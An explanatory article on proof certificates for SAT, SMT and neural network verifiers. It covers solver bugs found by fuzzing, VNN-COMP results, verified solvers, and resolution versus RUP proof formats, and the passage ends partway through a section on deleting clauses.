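# Proof certificates in SAT, SMT and model-checking solvers, and their use in neural network verification

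## Why an answer of "unsatisfiable" needs evidence

A proof certificate is a file that a solver writes alongside its answer so that a much simpler program can check the answer without relying on the solver. Engineers use solvers to search for faults in chips, software, access rules and, more recently, neural networks. They usually hope to learn that no fault exists, but that answer gives them nothing to inspect unless the solver also writes a proof.

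The simplest of these tools is the SAT (satisfiability) solver, which searches for true or false values of a formula's variables that make the whole formula true. Suppose a chip designer has rewritten a circuit to make it faster. She can write a formula that is true exactly when the old and new circuits give different outputs for the same input. If the solver finds values that make the formula true, she has an input on which the circuits differ. If no such values exist, the circuits give the same output for every input.

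An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver answers the same question for formulas that also contain numbers, strings, arrays and other data types. Amazon Web Services, for example, uses SMT solvers to check access policies for stored data. The formula describes a request that the policy allows but the organisation's general rules forbid, so the policy complies if no such request exists.

A model checker takes a description of a system that changes step by step, such as a processor or a railway signalling program. It checks whether any sequence of steps leads from a starting state to a bad one, such as two trains on the same stretch of track. A neural network verifier takes a trained network, a region of possible inputs and a requirement on the output, and searches the region for an input that breaks the requirement. For example, the region might contain every image that differs from a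 photograph of a stop sign by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the requirement might be that the network still classifies the image as a stop sign. An image in that region that the network gets wrong is an adversarial input.

In all four cases, the user hopes for a "no": no differing output, no forbidden request, no path to a collision, no adversarial image. People who use these tools to show that something is safe nearly always want this answer. Someone who plans deliveries with a SAT solver, by contrast, wants a "yes", and gets the plan along with it.

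### A formula with four clauses

A very small formula is enough to show the difficulty:

(x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y), (not x or not y)

Each bracket is a clause, an "or" of variables and negated variables. SAT solvers take a list of clauses that must all hold at once. An assignment sets every variable to true or false. A formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment makes all its clauses true, and unsatisfiable if no assignment does.

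Without the last clause, the remaining three are satisfiable, as the assignment "x true, y true" shows. To check this, one substitutes the values and confirms that each clause contains a true literal. The work grows only with the length of the formula. The check is valid however the solver found the values, even if a buggy solver guessed them.

With the fourth clause back in place, every assignment fails:

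| x | y | Clause that is false |
|---|---|---|
| false | false | (x or y) |
| false | true | (x or not y) |
| true | false | (not x or y) |
| true | true | (not x or not y) |

The table proves that the formula is unsatisfiable, but the method is impractical for much larger formulas because each further variable doubles the number of rows. A formula with 300 variables would need about 10<sup>90</sup> rows. *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (Baek, Carneiro and Heule, 2022) notes that modern solvers often deal with millions of variables and clauses. They do this by excluding large blocks of assignments at a time, and a single faulty step can exclude a block that contained a solution. If the solver then answers "unsatisfiable", the output looks the same as it would after a correct run, and the user has no values to substitute into the formula to check it. Baek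 and colleagues consider unsatisfiable formulas the real problem of proof-producing SAT solving, because a satisfiable formula already has an obvious certificate in its satisfying assignment.

A shorter argument also shows that the four clauses conflict. If x is false, the first clause requires y to be true and the second requires y to be false. If x is true, the third clause requires y to be true and the fourth requires y to be false. Both cases are impossible, so no assignment satisfies all four clauses. Anyone can check this argument against the clauses, line by line, without knowing who or what produced it. A solver that recorded its reasoning in this form would let the user check its answer in the same way.

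### Certificates and the programs that check them

A certificate is data that an algorithm outputs with its answer so that a separate program, the proof checker, can confirm that the answer is right. The checker reads the problem, the answer and the certificate, then accepts or rejects. An algorithm that produces a certificate with every answer is called a certifying algorithm. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) develops a general theory of these algorithms, with more than a dozen worked examples.

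Their introductory example is the problem of deciding whether the points of a graph, which are joined by edges, can be coloured red and green so that every edge joins a red point to a green one. A conventional program outputs only yes or no. A certifying program outputs a colouring if there is one, and otherwise a closed loop with an odd number of edges. Colours would have to alternate along the loop, which is impossible with an odd number of edges, so one such loop proves that the whole graph has no such colouring. A checker only has to confirm that the edges exist, that they form a closed loop and that their number is odd.

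Systems of linear equations work in a similar way. The equations a + b = 1 and 2a + 2b = 3 have no common solution. The certificate is a pair of multipliers, −2 for the first equation and 1 for the second: multiply, add, and the result is 0 = 1. In general, for a system written as Ax = b with a matrix A, a vector c such that cᵀA = 0 and cᵀb ≠ 0 shows that no solution exists. Gaussian elimination, the ordinary school method, can produce this vector as it goes along. (A close relative for inequalities does much of the work in certificates for neural networks.)

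Besides requiring that a certificate exist, McConnell and colleagues require that it be easy to check and that there be a simple proof that an accepted certificate implies a correct answer. The proof must be simple so that the user can understand it. For example, she has to see why an odd loop rules out a two-colouring, but she does not need to know the theorem that every graph without a two-colouring contains such a loop, which only explains why the program will always find something to output.

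The idea has several origins. Blum and Kannan's *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995) founded a theory of result checking in which a randomised checker tests a program's answer on one input by running the program on other inputs, generally without a certificate. Mehlhorn and Näher made certificates a design principle of LEDA, a library of graph and geometry algorithms, after its test for planar graphs had given wrong answers. George Necula and Peter Lee introduced proof-carrying code in the 1990s. An untrusted supplier attaches a certificate to its code, in the form of a proof that the code obeys a safety policy, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the code.

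*Certifying Algorithms for Automated Reasoning* (Bjørner, Heule and colleagues, 2025), the report of a seminar that brought the solver communities together, sets out three steps for using a solver. The user runs the solver and receives an answer with a proof. She then passes the original problem, the answer and the proof to a checker. She accepts the answer only if the checker accepts the proof. A rejection does not show that the answer is wrong, since the solver may have derived the answer correctly but recorded the proof badly, but it leaves the answer without support.

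A certificate changes the trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for the verdict to be correct. Without a certificate, the trusted base includes the solver, often several hundred thousand lines of heavily optimised code that its developers keep changing. Bjørner and colleagues note that the verification of control systems for trains and aircraft relies on solvers in this way, although even the best solvers are sometimes wrong. With a certificate, a checker replaces the solver in the trusted base, along with the compiler and machine used to run the checker, which may need only a few thousand lines of code. The formula stays in the trusted base either way, because a proof that it is unsatisfiable establishes nothing about the designer's circuits if the formula does not describe them.

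### One answer, or the whole program

A certificate shows only that a solver's answer to one problem is correct. A solver with a serious bug can still produce valid certificates on inputs that don't trigger the bug. The alternative is to prove the solver itself correct, after which its answers would need no further evidence. This has mostly been infeasible because the fastest solvers use techniques that, in the judgement of Bjørner and colleagues, go well beyond what formal verification can handle, and because changing the code can require more proof work.

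Checking each answer also catches errors that a proof that the solver is correct would miss. A verified solver can still go wrong if a faulty compiler translates it or if a memory chip flips a bit during a long computation. A correct checker rejects any proof that such an error has made invalid, and if the proof is still valid, the answer is right despite the error.

Testing provides weaker evidence than either. A developer can try a solver on thousands of formulas but often has no independent way to learn the right answer for a hard one, and passing every test doesn't show that the solver is correct on other formulas. McConnell and colleagues observe that certificates also improve testing, because a checker makes every input a usable test, even if nobody knew the answer beforehand.

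### How long must a certificate be?

In the colouring problem and the linear equations, both answers have short certificates. Whether the same is true for formulas is a major open question in complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require. Most researchers expect that it is not.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that is quick to check, where "short" and "quick" mean bounded by some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. "Is this formula satisfiable?" belongs to NP, with the satisfying assignment as certificate. The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a certificate, including "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" If every unsatisfiable formula also had a short certificate of its unsatisfiability, that question would be in NP too. NP and coNP would then be the same class,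 because one can translate every question in coNP into a question about unsatisfiability. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that NP differs from coNP exactly if every proof system for propositional logic has formulas whose shortest proofs outgrow every fixed power of the formula's length.

Nobody has proved that NP and coNP differ. A proof would also show that P, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve quickly, differs from NP. Swapping "yes" and "no" in a P problem gives another P problem, so if P and NP were equal, NP and coNP would be equal too. P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, when Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that the two differ at 96%. Krajicek (2026), in *On $NP \cap coNP$ proof complexity generators*, derives NP ≠ coNP, but from unproved assumptions. Known results are still far from a proof.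 For Frege systems, the textbook kind of logic with a few axioms and rules, the best known lower bound on proof length is quadratic and about three decades old, according to the open-problem entry *Beat Ω(n²)*, checked in August 2026.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, in which each clause has at most three variables, requires time that grows exponentially with the number n of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. The record of a run that finds no solution is a proof of unsatisfiability, so every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula has a proof of subexponential length. Such a proof can still be far longer than any fixed power of n, so whether NP equals coNP remains open. The result also doesn't change the daily work of solvers. OpenAI found a similar algorithm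 at the same time, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from its parameters that even the faster version is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, which covers anything that a computer could store.

Certificates are still practical, because a proof only has to be manageable compared with the run that found the answer, not short compared with the formula. A solver that stops after an hour has done an hour of reasoning, and if it can record each step with little extra work, the proof is about as long as the run. Some formulas have no proof of reasonable length in the solver's style of reasoning, but the solver does not finish on those, so there is no answer to certify. Checking time depends on how much detail the solver records. Baek and colleagues report that checking takes about twice the solving time for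 the standard SAT format and a negligible fraction of it for a more detailed one.

This approach has worked on quite large problems. McConnell and colleagues cite a round trip through 85,900 cities that was certified as the shortest. The hard part is again proving a negative statement, that no shorter trip exists. The certificate divides all possible trips into cases and gives a lower bound on the trip length in each case.

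The requirement that each step take little work to write down is restrictive, though. A proof format must be able to express the solver's reasoning in few steps, yet be simple enough that the checker stays almost trivial. Bjørner and colleagues describe this tension as central to the subject. For instance, the solver CryptoMiniSat can treat certain groups of clauses as linear equations and solve them by Gaussian elimination. This reasoning becomes long and awkward when translated into steps on clauses, and Baek and colleagues report that entrants in SAT competitions switched off Gaussian elimination because the proofs were too hard to produce or took as much time as the method saved.

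## The case for certifying every answer

The argument for making solvers write a proof with every "unsatisfiable" answer has five premises:

1. Solvers sometimes report "unsatisfiable" for a formula that has a solution.
2. Testing finds the bugs behind such answers but cannot show that none remain.
3. Proving a whole solver correct costs too much speed or leaves out too many techniques, and it gives no protection against faulty hardware.
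4. A proof checker can be far simpler than the solver whose answers it checks.
5. Writing and checking the proofs takes an acceptable amount of time, storage and programming work.

Bjørner and colleagues make much the same argument and call solvers' occasional wrong answers the field's "dirty little secret". They also develop certifying solvers and proof checkers, so each premise needs independent evidence.

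### Wrong answers from leading solvers

Much of the evidence that solvers err comes from fuzzing, which means running a program on many random inputs and watching for crashes and wrong outputs. In *Fuzzing and Delta-Debugging SMT Solvers*, Brummayer and Biere (2009) generated random formulas that followed the grammar of the solvers' input language and tested the solvers as black boxes. They concentrated on arrays and bit-vectors (fixed-length binary numbers) and found critical bugs and incorrect results in leading solvers. Clark Barrett, who develops SMT solvers, announced the tools to his colleagues in *New SMT debugging tools available* (2009). He called the number of bugs impressive and said many developers had already vowed never to release a new version without running the tools.

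*Automated Testing and Debugging of SAT and QBF Solvers* (Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere, 2010) tested SAT solvers the same way, with three fuzzers. The simplest drew random clauses of three literals, usually with three to five clauses per variable, a range in which such formulas tend to be hard. Another arranged the variables in layers and mostly connected variables close together, to imitate the structure of industrial formulas. The third built random circuits and translated them into clauses. Each fuzzer produced 10,000 formulas, and each solver had 30 seconds per formula. If one solver printed an assignment that satisfied a formula, every solver that had answered "unsatisfiable" was wrong.

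| Solvers taken from | Solvers tested | With any defect | With wrong answers about satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Competition 2007 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| SAT Competition 2009 | 16 | 3 | 0 |

Some of the faulty solvers were among the best. PicoSAT had come second in the industrial category in 2007. Brummayer and colleagues took a formula of more than a thousand clauses on which it failed and let a program delete parts of it for as long as the failure persisted. Four clauses were left:

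(not a or not b), (a or not b), (b), (not c or not d)

The third clause requires b to be true. The first clause then requires a to be false, but the second requires a to be true, so the formula is unsatisfiable. PicoSAT still printed a "solution". Another solver, March_ks, made the same error on a five-clause formula and reported that it had verified the solution. A user can catch either error by substituting the values into the formula, but this check doesn't work for a wrong "unsatisfiable" answer.

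By the 2009 competition, the solvers in the sample no longer gave wrong answers, though some still crashed or returned invalid assignments. The maturing of SAT solvers may partly explain this improvement, but the test was also light. It took less than a day, and when all the solvers agreed on "unsatisfiable", Brummayer and colleagues did not check further because they thought it highly unlikely that all of them were wrong.

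A good record on standard benchmarks is also weak evidence that a solver is correct. In the first two competitions for answer set programming, a related way of stating search problems as logical rules, the judges found incorrect results from very few solvers on very few problems. Brummayer and Järvisalo then fuzzed answer set solvers and found various kinds of wrong behaviour.

SMT solvers continued to make errors long after the developers' vow. In his later talk *Proof Certificates in Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, Barrett said that solvers disagree at the SMT competition every year and that fuzzers still often find bugs. Fuzzers have also improved. Some built since 2020 take an existing formula and assign a value to each variable. They keep the parts of the formula that are true under these values, negate the parts that are false, and combine the results into a new formula. The assigned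 values satisfy the new formula, so a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" is wrong, and the error can be detected without a second solver.

Rare errors matter more when people call the solver more often. Barrett mentions that Amazon Web Services calls SMT solvers billions of times a day for security decisions. At a billion calls a day, one wrong answer in a million would mean a thousand wrong answers daily, and some of them could let a faulty access policy through.

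### False "verified" verdicts on neural networks

Neural network verifiers are younger than SAT solvers and have had less testing. Their developers meet in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, in which each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A year later eleven teams entered thirteen tools, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, recorded at least one fault for eight of them on the main set of 3,373 problems:

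| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These numbers include false alarms and counterexamples that a tool failed to output properly, as well as false "verified" verdicts. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

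One benchmark contains 186 problems about ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Three tools solved all of them and found that the property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47. ACT solved 132 of the 139 and 46 of the 47, and made three errors. At most one of those errors could involve a failing property, so at least two were false alarms, where ACT reported a violation of a property that holds.

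SobolBox made both of its errors on a benchmark of 21 problems about networks that generate images of a road with a vehicle ahead. The tool evaluates the network at many sample points, searches for extreme outputs near the most promising ones, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The two leading tools each proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. SobolBox found counterexamples to only 10, which suggests that it wrongly reported that the other two failing properties hold. The competition also credited it with nine properties that hold, one more than any other tool proved. SobolBox proved none of the nine, but it earned points for them because nobody produced a counterexample.

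In general, a correct verdict earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer. If the tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply a valid counterexample; otherwise the verdict "holds" stands. A false "holds" therefore counts as correct if no tool finds a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one fault against 3,164 problems solved. This is a good record, but it includes only errors that the competition could detect.

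Two benchmarks address this by including problems whose answers are known in advance. SoundnessBench, contributed by the developers of α,β-CROWN, has 60 problems on two networks. For some of the properties to be verified, the developers planted counterexamples and made them hard to find with projected gradient descent, the usual attack, which repeatedly changes the input a little in the direction that most harms the output. A verifier that reports that such a property holds is wrong.

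Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark instead gets its correct answers from SAT formulas. He generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 100 variables and encoded each as a small network with one input per variable. The network's first output reaches 1 on an input of zeros and ones exactly when those values satisfy the formula. Its second output is positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the specification excludes such inputs as counterexamples. The property therefore has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a wrong result from the verifier is also a wrong answer to the SAT problem.

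Problems of this kind can expose an unsound verifier, but they reveal little about how often it errs on ordinary networks. In 2026 the organisers did not score tools against the known answers, though Ladner and colleagues list this as an idea for future editions. The evidence on neural networks therefore shows that verifiers give wrong verdicts, but not how many of their "verified" verdicts are false.

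### Testing and second opinions

SAT solving was once in the same position. On the results page of the SAT Competition's *minisat hack track* (2009), the organisers warned that "An UNSATISFIABLE answer is not reliable." A program verified every satisfying assignment, but for "unsatisfiable" the organisers could check only that no other solver had found a solution. The SAT Competition excluded a solver from a category's ranking if it gave a wrong answer there, but a wrong "unsatisfiable" would go undetected on the hardest formulas, which only one solver could finish.

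Comparing several solvers is still useful. It needs no change to any solver, and it exposed the wrong answers in the fuzzing studies. It would also be powerful if the solvers' errors were reliably independent. Suppose that each of two solvers wrongly answers "unsatisfiable" on one satisfiable formula in 10,000. With independent errors, both would be wrong on one in 100 million. But if they share even a tenth of their errors, both are wrong on about one in 100,000, a thousand times as often. Shared errors are quite likely in practice, because developers reuse one another's code and ideas. Every entrant in the minisat hack track, for instance, was a modified version of MiniSat.

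A majority vote has the same weakness. Brummayer and colleagues had to use one for QBF solvers, which handle formulas with "for all" and "there exists", because their answers are much harder to validate. They treated an answer as correct if at least 90% of the solvers agreed on it. This is reasonable for finding bugs, but with a certificate, a single solver can prove that its answer is correct even if all the others disagree.

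Even extensive testing of a single solver can leave room for many errors. If a solver passes n random tests without an error, its error rate on inputs of that kind is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 30,000 tests the bound is one in 10,000, which would still permit 100,000 wrong answers a day at a billion calls a day. The bound also doesn't apply to other kinds of input. For example, many applications keep a solver running and send it a sequence of related questions, and a bug may appear only after a particular sequence. *Model-Based Testing for Verification Back-ends* (Artho, Biere and Seidl, 2013) presents a method for testing solvers used inside verification tools, partly to fuzz this kind of use.

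Some bugs don't appear every time a solver runs on the same input. MiraXTv3, a multithreaded solver from the 2007 competition, reported the same formula as satisfiable on some runs and unsatisfiable on others, depending on how the computer scheduled the threads. A developer could test the solver on that formula, get the right answer and release the solver with the bug still in it.

Engineers rely on tested software everywhere and rarely demand certainty, which is reasonable for many uses of solvers. If a solver used to find bugs misses one, the user is no worse off than before. Relying on testing alone is much harder to justify when an "unsatisfiable" answer is itself the evidence of safety, because no later step is likely to reveal that the answer was wrong.

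### Verified solvers

If testing cannot exclude bugs, a mathematical proof that the solver's code is correct might. *Trusting SAT Solvers / Proofs* (Biere, 2022) calls IsaSAT the most advanced attempt at this. IsaSAT's main developer, Mathias Fleury, wrote the solver together with a proof of its correctness in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

A verified solver has advantages over a certifying one. It writes no proof file and needs no checker, so the user waits only for the answer. Its developers prove it correct once for all inputs, whereas a certifying solver may run for a day and then produce a proof that the checker rejects. The developers may also have proved that it always finishes. For someone with many easy formulas, a verified solver could be the better choice even if it is somewhat slower.

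The difficulty with using a verified solver is that it is slower, by an amount that depends on the formula. In Biere's judgement, verified solvers lag behind the state of the art, and developers usually have to write them from scratch because existing, highly tuned code is too hard to verify. He also points out that "verified" can mean that the answers are right, that the solver always answers, that it terminates, or that all this holds for the code that actually runs and not only for a model of it.

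Barrett points out that verifying a solver also tends to freeze its code, because each change requires more proof work. Solver developers compete on speed every year and will not easily accept that. Even a verified solver does not protect its users against hardware failures, which Bjørner and colleagues consider unavoidable in large-scale computations.

The effort that verification takes may be changing, because AI systems now write much of the code. Vibecheck, a verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second at VNN-COMP 2026. It solved 3,108 problems, against 3,164 for the winner, and Ladner and colleagues recorded no incorrect results for it. Vibecheck has no proof of correctness, so it is not an example of AI-written verified code, but it shows how little effort it now takes to write a competitive verifier.

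If AI systems can also write the correctness proofs, and rewrite them after each change, the objections about labour and frozen code become much weaker. A proof assistant would check the proofs, so the user would not have to trust the AI. The judgement that full verification is out of reach would then be the part of the argument most likely to become outdated. But checking answers also matters more if AI can easily produce solvers that no human has read closely, and adding certificates to such a solver should remain a smaller task than verifying it fully. The checker rejects the proof if the AI makes a mistake in the proof-writing code, whereas a mistake in a solver without certificates may go unnoticed.

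### How simple the checker is, and what it costs

So far the argument only shows that the alternatives fall short. Whether certificates do better depends on the checker, and for SMT solvers Barrett gives some figures:

| Program | Role | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 | SMT solver | 500,000 |
| cvc5 | SMT solver | 300,000 |
| Carcara | proof checker | 12,000 |
| LFSC | proof checker | 5,500, plus 2,000 lines of proof rules |

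Measured in lines of code, the LFSC checker and its rules are a fortieth of the size of cvc5. This is a rough measure, because a short program can still contain a subtle error. The checker confirms that each proof step follows a rule, but if any rule in the 2,000 lines of rules is wrong, it will accept false proofs even if its own code has no bugs.

The danger grows with the number of rules. Bjørner and colleagues favour certificates, but they concede that SMT researchers have mostly designed very expressive proof systems to cover all the theories, and that it is hard even to tell whether such a system is consistent, meaning that it cannot prove a contradiction without any assumptions. They also consider one approach in constraint programming unsatisfactory, because the solver justifies its conclusions with reasons so expressive that a simple checker cannot verify them efficiently, and the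 user has to trust them.

An alternative is to translate the problem into a simpler language first and write the whole proof in that language. This keeps the checker small, but the translation becomes part of the trusted base unless somebody verifies it too. Checkers also have bugs, some of which were found as recently as November 2026.

Whether a checker is simpler than its solver is an empirical question that has to be answered separately for each field. The claim that it is simpler would fail if the checker had to search for missing steps as the solver does, if every new solving technique required new trusted rules, or if checkers accepted false proofs about as often as solvers give false answers. SAT solving has done well on all three points. Its standard proof format is simple enough that researchers have formally verified checkers for it.

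The overhead varies just as much. It includes the time the solver spends writing the proof, the space to store it, the time to check it and the work of adding proof-writing to an existing solver. SAT solvers again have the most favourable figures, with checking usually taking at most a small multiple of the solving time, but even their proofs can be enormous. Biere cites the problem of colouring the numbers from 1 to n red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5) has a single colour. This is possible for n = 7,824 but not for n = 7,825. The formula for n = 7,825 has fewer than 20,000 clauses, but Heule, Kullmann and Marek's proof that it is unsatisfiable took up 200 terabytes. That size was acceptable for a mathematical theorem, which needs to be proved only once, but would not be for a nightly check of a chip design.

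Much of the effort in certifying an SMT solver's answers is programming. Barrett and his colleagues spent two years rewriting the proof module of CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, because the old one was inadequate. At the time, he also considered efficient proof collection, a standard proof format and checking at scale to be unsolved problems.

Certificates are impractical in a field if developers have to switch off their best techniques to produce proofs, if checking regularly takes longer than users can wait, or if proofs outgrow the available storage. Users can accept some of these problems when only a few answers matter. Certifying every answer is much more demanding, and is feasible only if the overhead is low enough for people to leave proof-writing on by default.

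### Debugging and audits

Proofs also help developers find bugs in solvers, even when nobody doubts the answer. A solver can reason wrongly and still reach the right answer by luck, and an ordinary test will then pass. A proof check fails at the faulty step, so it reveals the bug before it causes a wrong answer and shows developers where to look. Bjørner and colleagues report that such bugs can otherwise be next to impossible to discover. Hardware model checkers have also produced certificates that turned out to be invalid.

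Writing down the rules behind a solver's steps can also improve the solver. Developers sometimes notice that the proof system allows a stronger step than their code takes. Barrett found that this work uncovered existing problems in the code and forced developers to make it more modular.

If a company stores the problem, the answer and the proof, an auditor can check the answer years later without access to the solver, which may be secret or no longer exist. Biere notes that some industries already require certification of solver runs, and gives the example of railway interlocking, the systems that keep trains off conflicting routes. The ability to audit answers may be a stronger reason for adoption than the error rate of solvers, because a regulator approving a system needs evidence she can examine herself, even if the solver has never been wrong.

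Bjørner and colleagues also hope that proofs can help explain why an answer is right. This is the least convincing of their secondary reasons, at least for large problems. An engineer can learn from a short proof which few requirements conflict. A 200-terabyte proof establishes that no colouring exists, but she could not read it in a lifetime, and running a checker on it does not explain why the colouring first fails at 7,825.

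## Recording a SAT solver's learned clauses as a proof

Most modern SAT solvers produce nearly all of a proof as a by-product of their search. They use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), in which the solver adds a clause to the formula at each dead end to avoid reaching it again. These clauses follow from the original ones, so the solver can write a proof by saving them to a file in the order it learns them.

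### How a solver learns a clause

The four-clause formula from the beginning is enough to show the method:

1. (x or y)
2. (x or not y)
3. (not x or y)
4. (not x or not y)

The solver starts with a decision, which is a guess at the value of one variable, such as x being false. It then propagates, which means that when all but one of a clause's literals (variables or their negations) are false, it sets the remaining literal to true. Clause 1 therefore forces y to be true. Both literals of clause 2 are now false, so the solver has reached a conflict.

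The solver then traces the conflict back to its causes. Clause 2 is false because x is false and y is true, and y is true only because clause 1 forced it when x was false. The guess that x is false is therefore the only cause, so the solver learns the clause (x) and undoes the guess.

The new clause has only one literal, so x must be true. Clause 3 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 4 false. This second conflict doesn't depend on any guess, so the solver answers "unsatisfiable".

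Learned clauses save much work in larger formulas. A learned clause with three literals rules out an eighth of all assignments, almost none of which the solver will have tried.

### Resolution proofs

When the solver traces a conflict back to its causes, it is applying a rule called resolution. The rule takes two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation, and joins what remains:

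from (x or A) and (not x or B), conclude (A or B)

A and B stand for any further literals. If x is false, A must hold, and if x is true, B must hold, so the conclusion follows either way. In the example, the solver resolved clauses 1 and 2 on y to get (x). A resolution proof of unsatisfiability is a list of such steps that ends in the empty clause, which has no literals and can't be true:

| Number | Clause | Resolved from |
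|---|---|---|
| 5 | (x) | 1 and 2 |
| 6 | (not x) | 3 and 4 |
| 7 | empty clause | 5 and 6 |

Two papers at the same chip-design conference in 2003 showed how to get checkable proofs from the fast solvers of the time. The first, Zhang and Malik's *Validating SAT Solvers Using an Independent Resolution-Based Checker*, used resolution. They changed the solver zchaff to record, for each learned clause, the ID numbers of the clauses it was derived from. The change took fewer than twenty lines of code and slowed the solver by 1.7% to 12% on twelve formulas, mostly from chip design.

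The recorded file, called a trace, omits the learned clauses, so the checker has to rebuild them by resolution. Checking was still much faster than solving. On the hardest formula, the solver needed almost four hours and the checker eleven minutes. Memory was the bigger problem. One version of the checker started at the final conflict and rebuilt only the clauses it needed, but it had to load the whole trace and ran out of memory on the two hardest formulas. Another version went through the trace from the start and discarded each clause after its last use. It took about twice as long but finished all twelve formulas.

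### Reverse unit propagation

In the other 2003 paper, Goldberg and Novikov's *Verification of Proofs of Unsatisfiability for CNF Formulas*, their solver BerkMin saved each learned clause but not its derivation, so the checker had to work out why the clause followed. Such a list of clauses is called a clausal proof, and the test used to check each clause was later named reverse unit propagation (RUP).

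A clause C is a RUP clause with respect to a formula F if setting every literal of C to false and then propagating in F leads to a conflict. The conflict shows that no assignment can satisfy F and make C false, so C follows from F. A RUP proof is a list of clauses that ends in the empty clause, where each clause is a RUP clause with respect to the original formula plus the clauses before it.

For the four-clause formula, the proof has two steps:

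| Clause to add | Assume | Propagate | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x) | x false | clause 1 forces y true | clause 2 is false |
| empty clause | nothing | (x) forces x true, then clause 3 forces y true | clause 4 is false |

The proof can't skip the first step. The empty clause follows from the original four clauses, but it fails the RUP test against them because each has two literals, so propagation never starts. The test therefore misses many clauses that do follow, but it is quick and involves no guessing, and the solver's learned clauses supply the intermediate steps.

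Learned clauses always pass the test, because making their literals false leads to a conflict by propagation, which is why the solver learned them, and the checker repeats that propagation. Goldberg and Novikov largely assumed this, and Paul Beame, Henry Kautz and Ashish Sabharwal proved it in 2004. A clause that a buggy solver derived by faulty reasoning can also pass, but this does no harm, because any clause that passes follows from the formula.

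Writing the proofs took about 10% of BerkMin's running time. Checking them typically took two to three times as long as solving, whereas Zhang and Malik's checker had always been faster than the solver. The advantage of clausal proofs was their smaller size. Goldberg and Novikov estimated that on 19 of 24 hard formulas from hardware verification, the clausal proof contained fewer literals than the corresponding resolution proof had steps. For one processor design, the clausal proof took up 257 megabytes and fitted into the computer's memory, while they estimated that the resolution proof would have needed more than two gigabytes.

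Which kind of proof is smaller depends on how the solver learns. Listing the numbers of the clauses used to derive a learned clause takes less space when the solver derives a long clause from two or three others, but writing out the learned clause takes far less space when it is short and derived from hundreds.

### Which kind of proof is better?

Allen Van Gelder gave RUP its name and made the format more general. A RUP proof may contain any clause that passes the test, whether or not the solver learned it from a conflict. In Van Gelder's *Producing and Verifying Extremely Large Propositional Refutations*, he compared the formats on formulas from Goldberg and Novikov's experiments, with zchaff as the solver. He also included full resolution proofs, which write out every intermediate clause:

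| | Full resolution proof | Resolution trace | RUP proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded for each learned clause | every resolution step, with its result | numbers of the clauses to resolve | the clause itself |
| Typical size | 100% | about 1% | about 5% |
| Checker's task | confirm each step | carry out the steps | find a conflict by propagation |

The full proofs were about a hundred times shorter than Goldberg and Novikov had estimated. Part of the difference may be due to the solver, and may also arise because zchaff's proofs left out learned clauses it had not needed. Still, resolution proofs of hard formulas were more feasible than they had seemed, and Van Gelder's checker verified some that were larger than 1,600 gigabytes.

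He had a reason to want them in spite of their size. Each line of a full resolution proof names two earlier clauses and their result, so a program can check it with a handful of memory registers. Van Gelder argued that trust has to end somewhere, and that it should end at a program so elementary that people can verify it by reading it. A RUP checker is more complicated. He therefore proposed that solvers write RUP proofs and that a separate, untrusted program expand them into full resolution proofs. This worked well on many formulas, but on two families the expanded proofs were up to 110 times as long as those from a trace, which had told the checker which clauses to use. (Later formats add similar hints to clausal proofs.)

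RUP proofs prevailed in practice because they are easier to output. A solver can write one with a few extra lines of code and without keeping anything extra in memory. Producing a resolution proof can increase a solver's memory use a hundredfold, according to *Validating Unsatisfiability Results* (Heule, Manthey and Philipp, 2014). Resolution proofs also complicate useful techniques. For instance, after analysing a conflict, most solvers shorten the learned clause by removing superfluous literals. The solver can simply write the shorter clause in a RUP proof, but for a resolution proof it has to work out a correct order of resolution steps that derives the clause. This requires several changes to the solver, as Heule and Biere explain in *Satisfiability Solvers*.

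The 2013 SAT Competition accepted both resolution and clausal proofs, and every solver in the tracks that required proofs used clausal ones. Bryant, Setzer and colleagues (2025) report that the SMT solver Z3 replaced its resolution proofs with a clausal (RUP) format in September 2022. Resolution proofs are still needed for some purposes, such as computing interpolants, which are formulas that certain model checkers extract from a proof to approximate the states a system can reach.

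### Deleting clauses

Clausal proofs are slow to check, especially if the checker tests each clause from scratch. Van Gelder tried this on one of the easier formulas, with a proof of about 13,000 clauses, and it took 4.2 hours. Expanding the whole proof in one run and checking the result took seven seconds.

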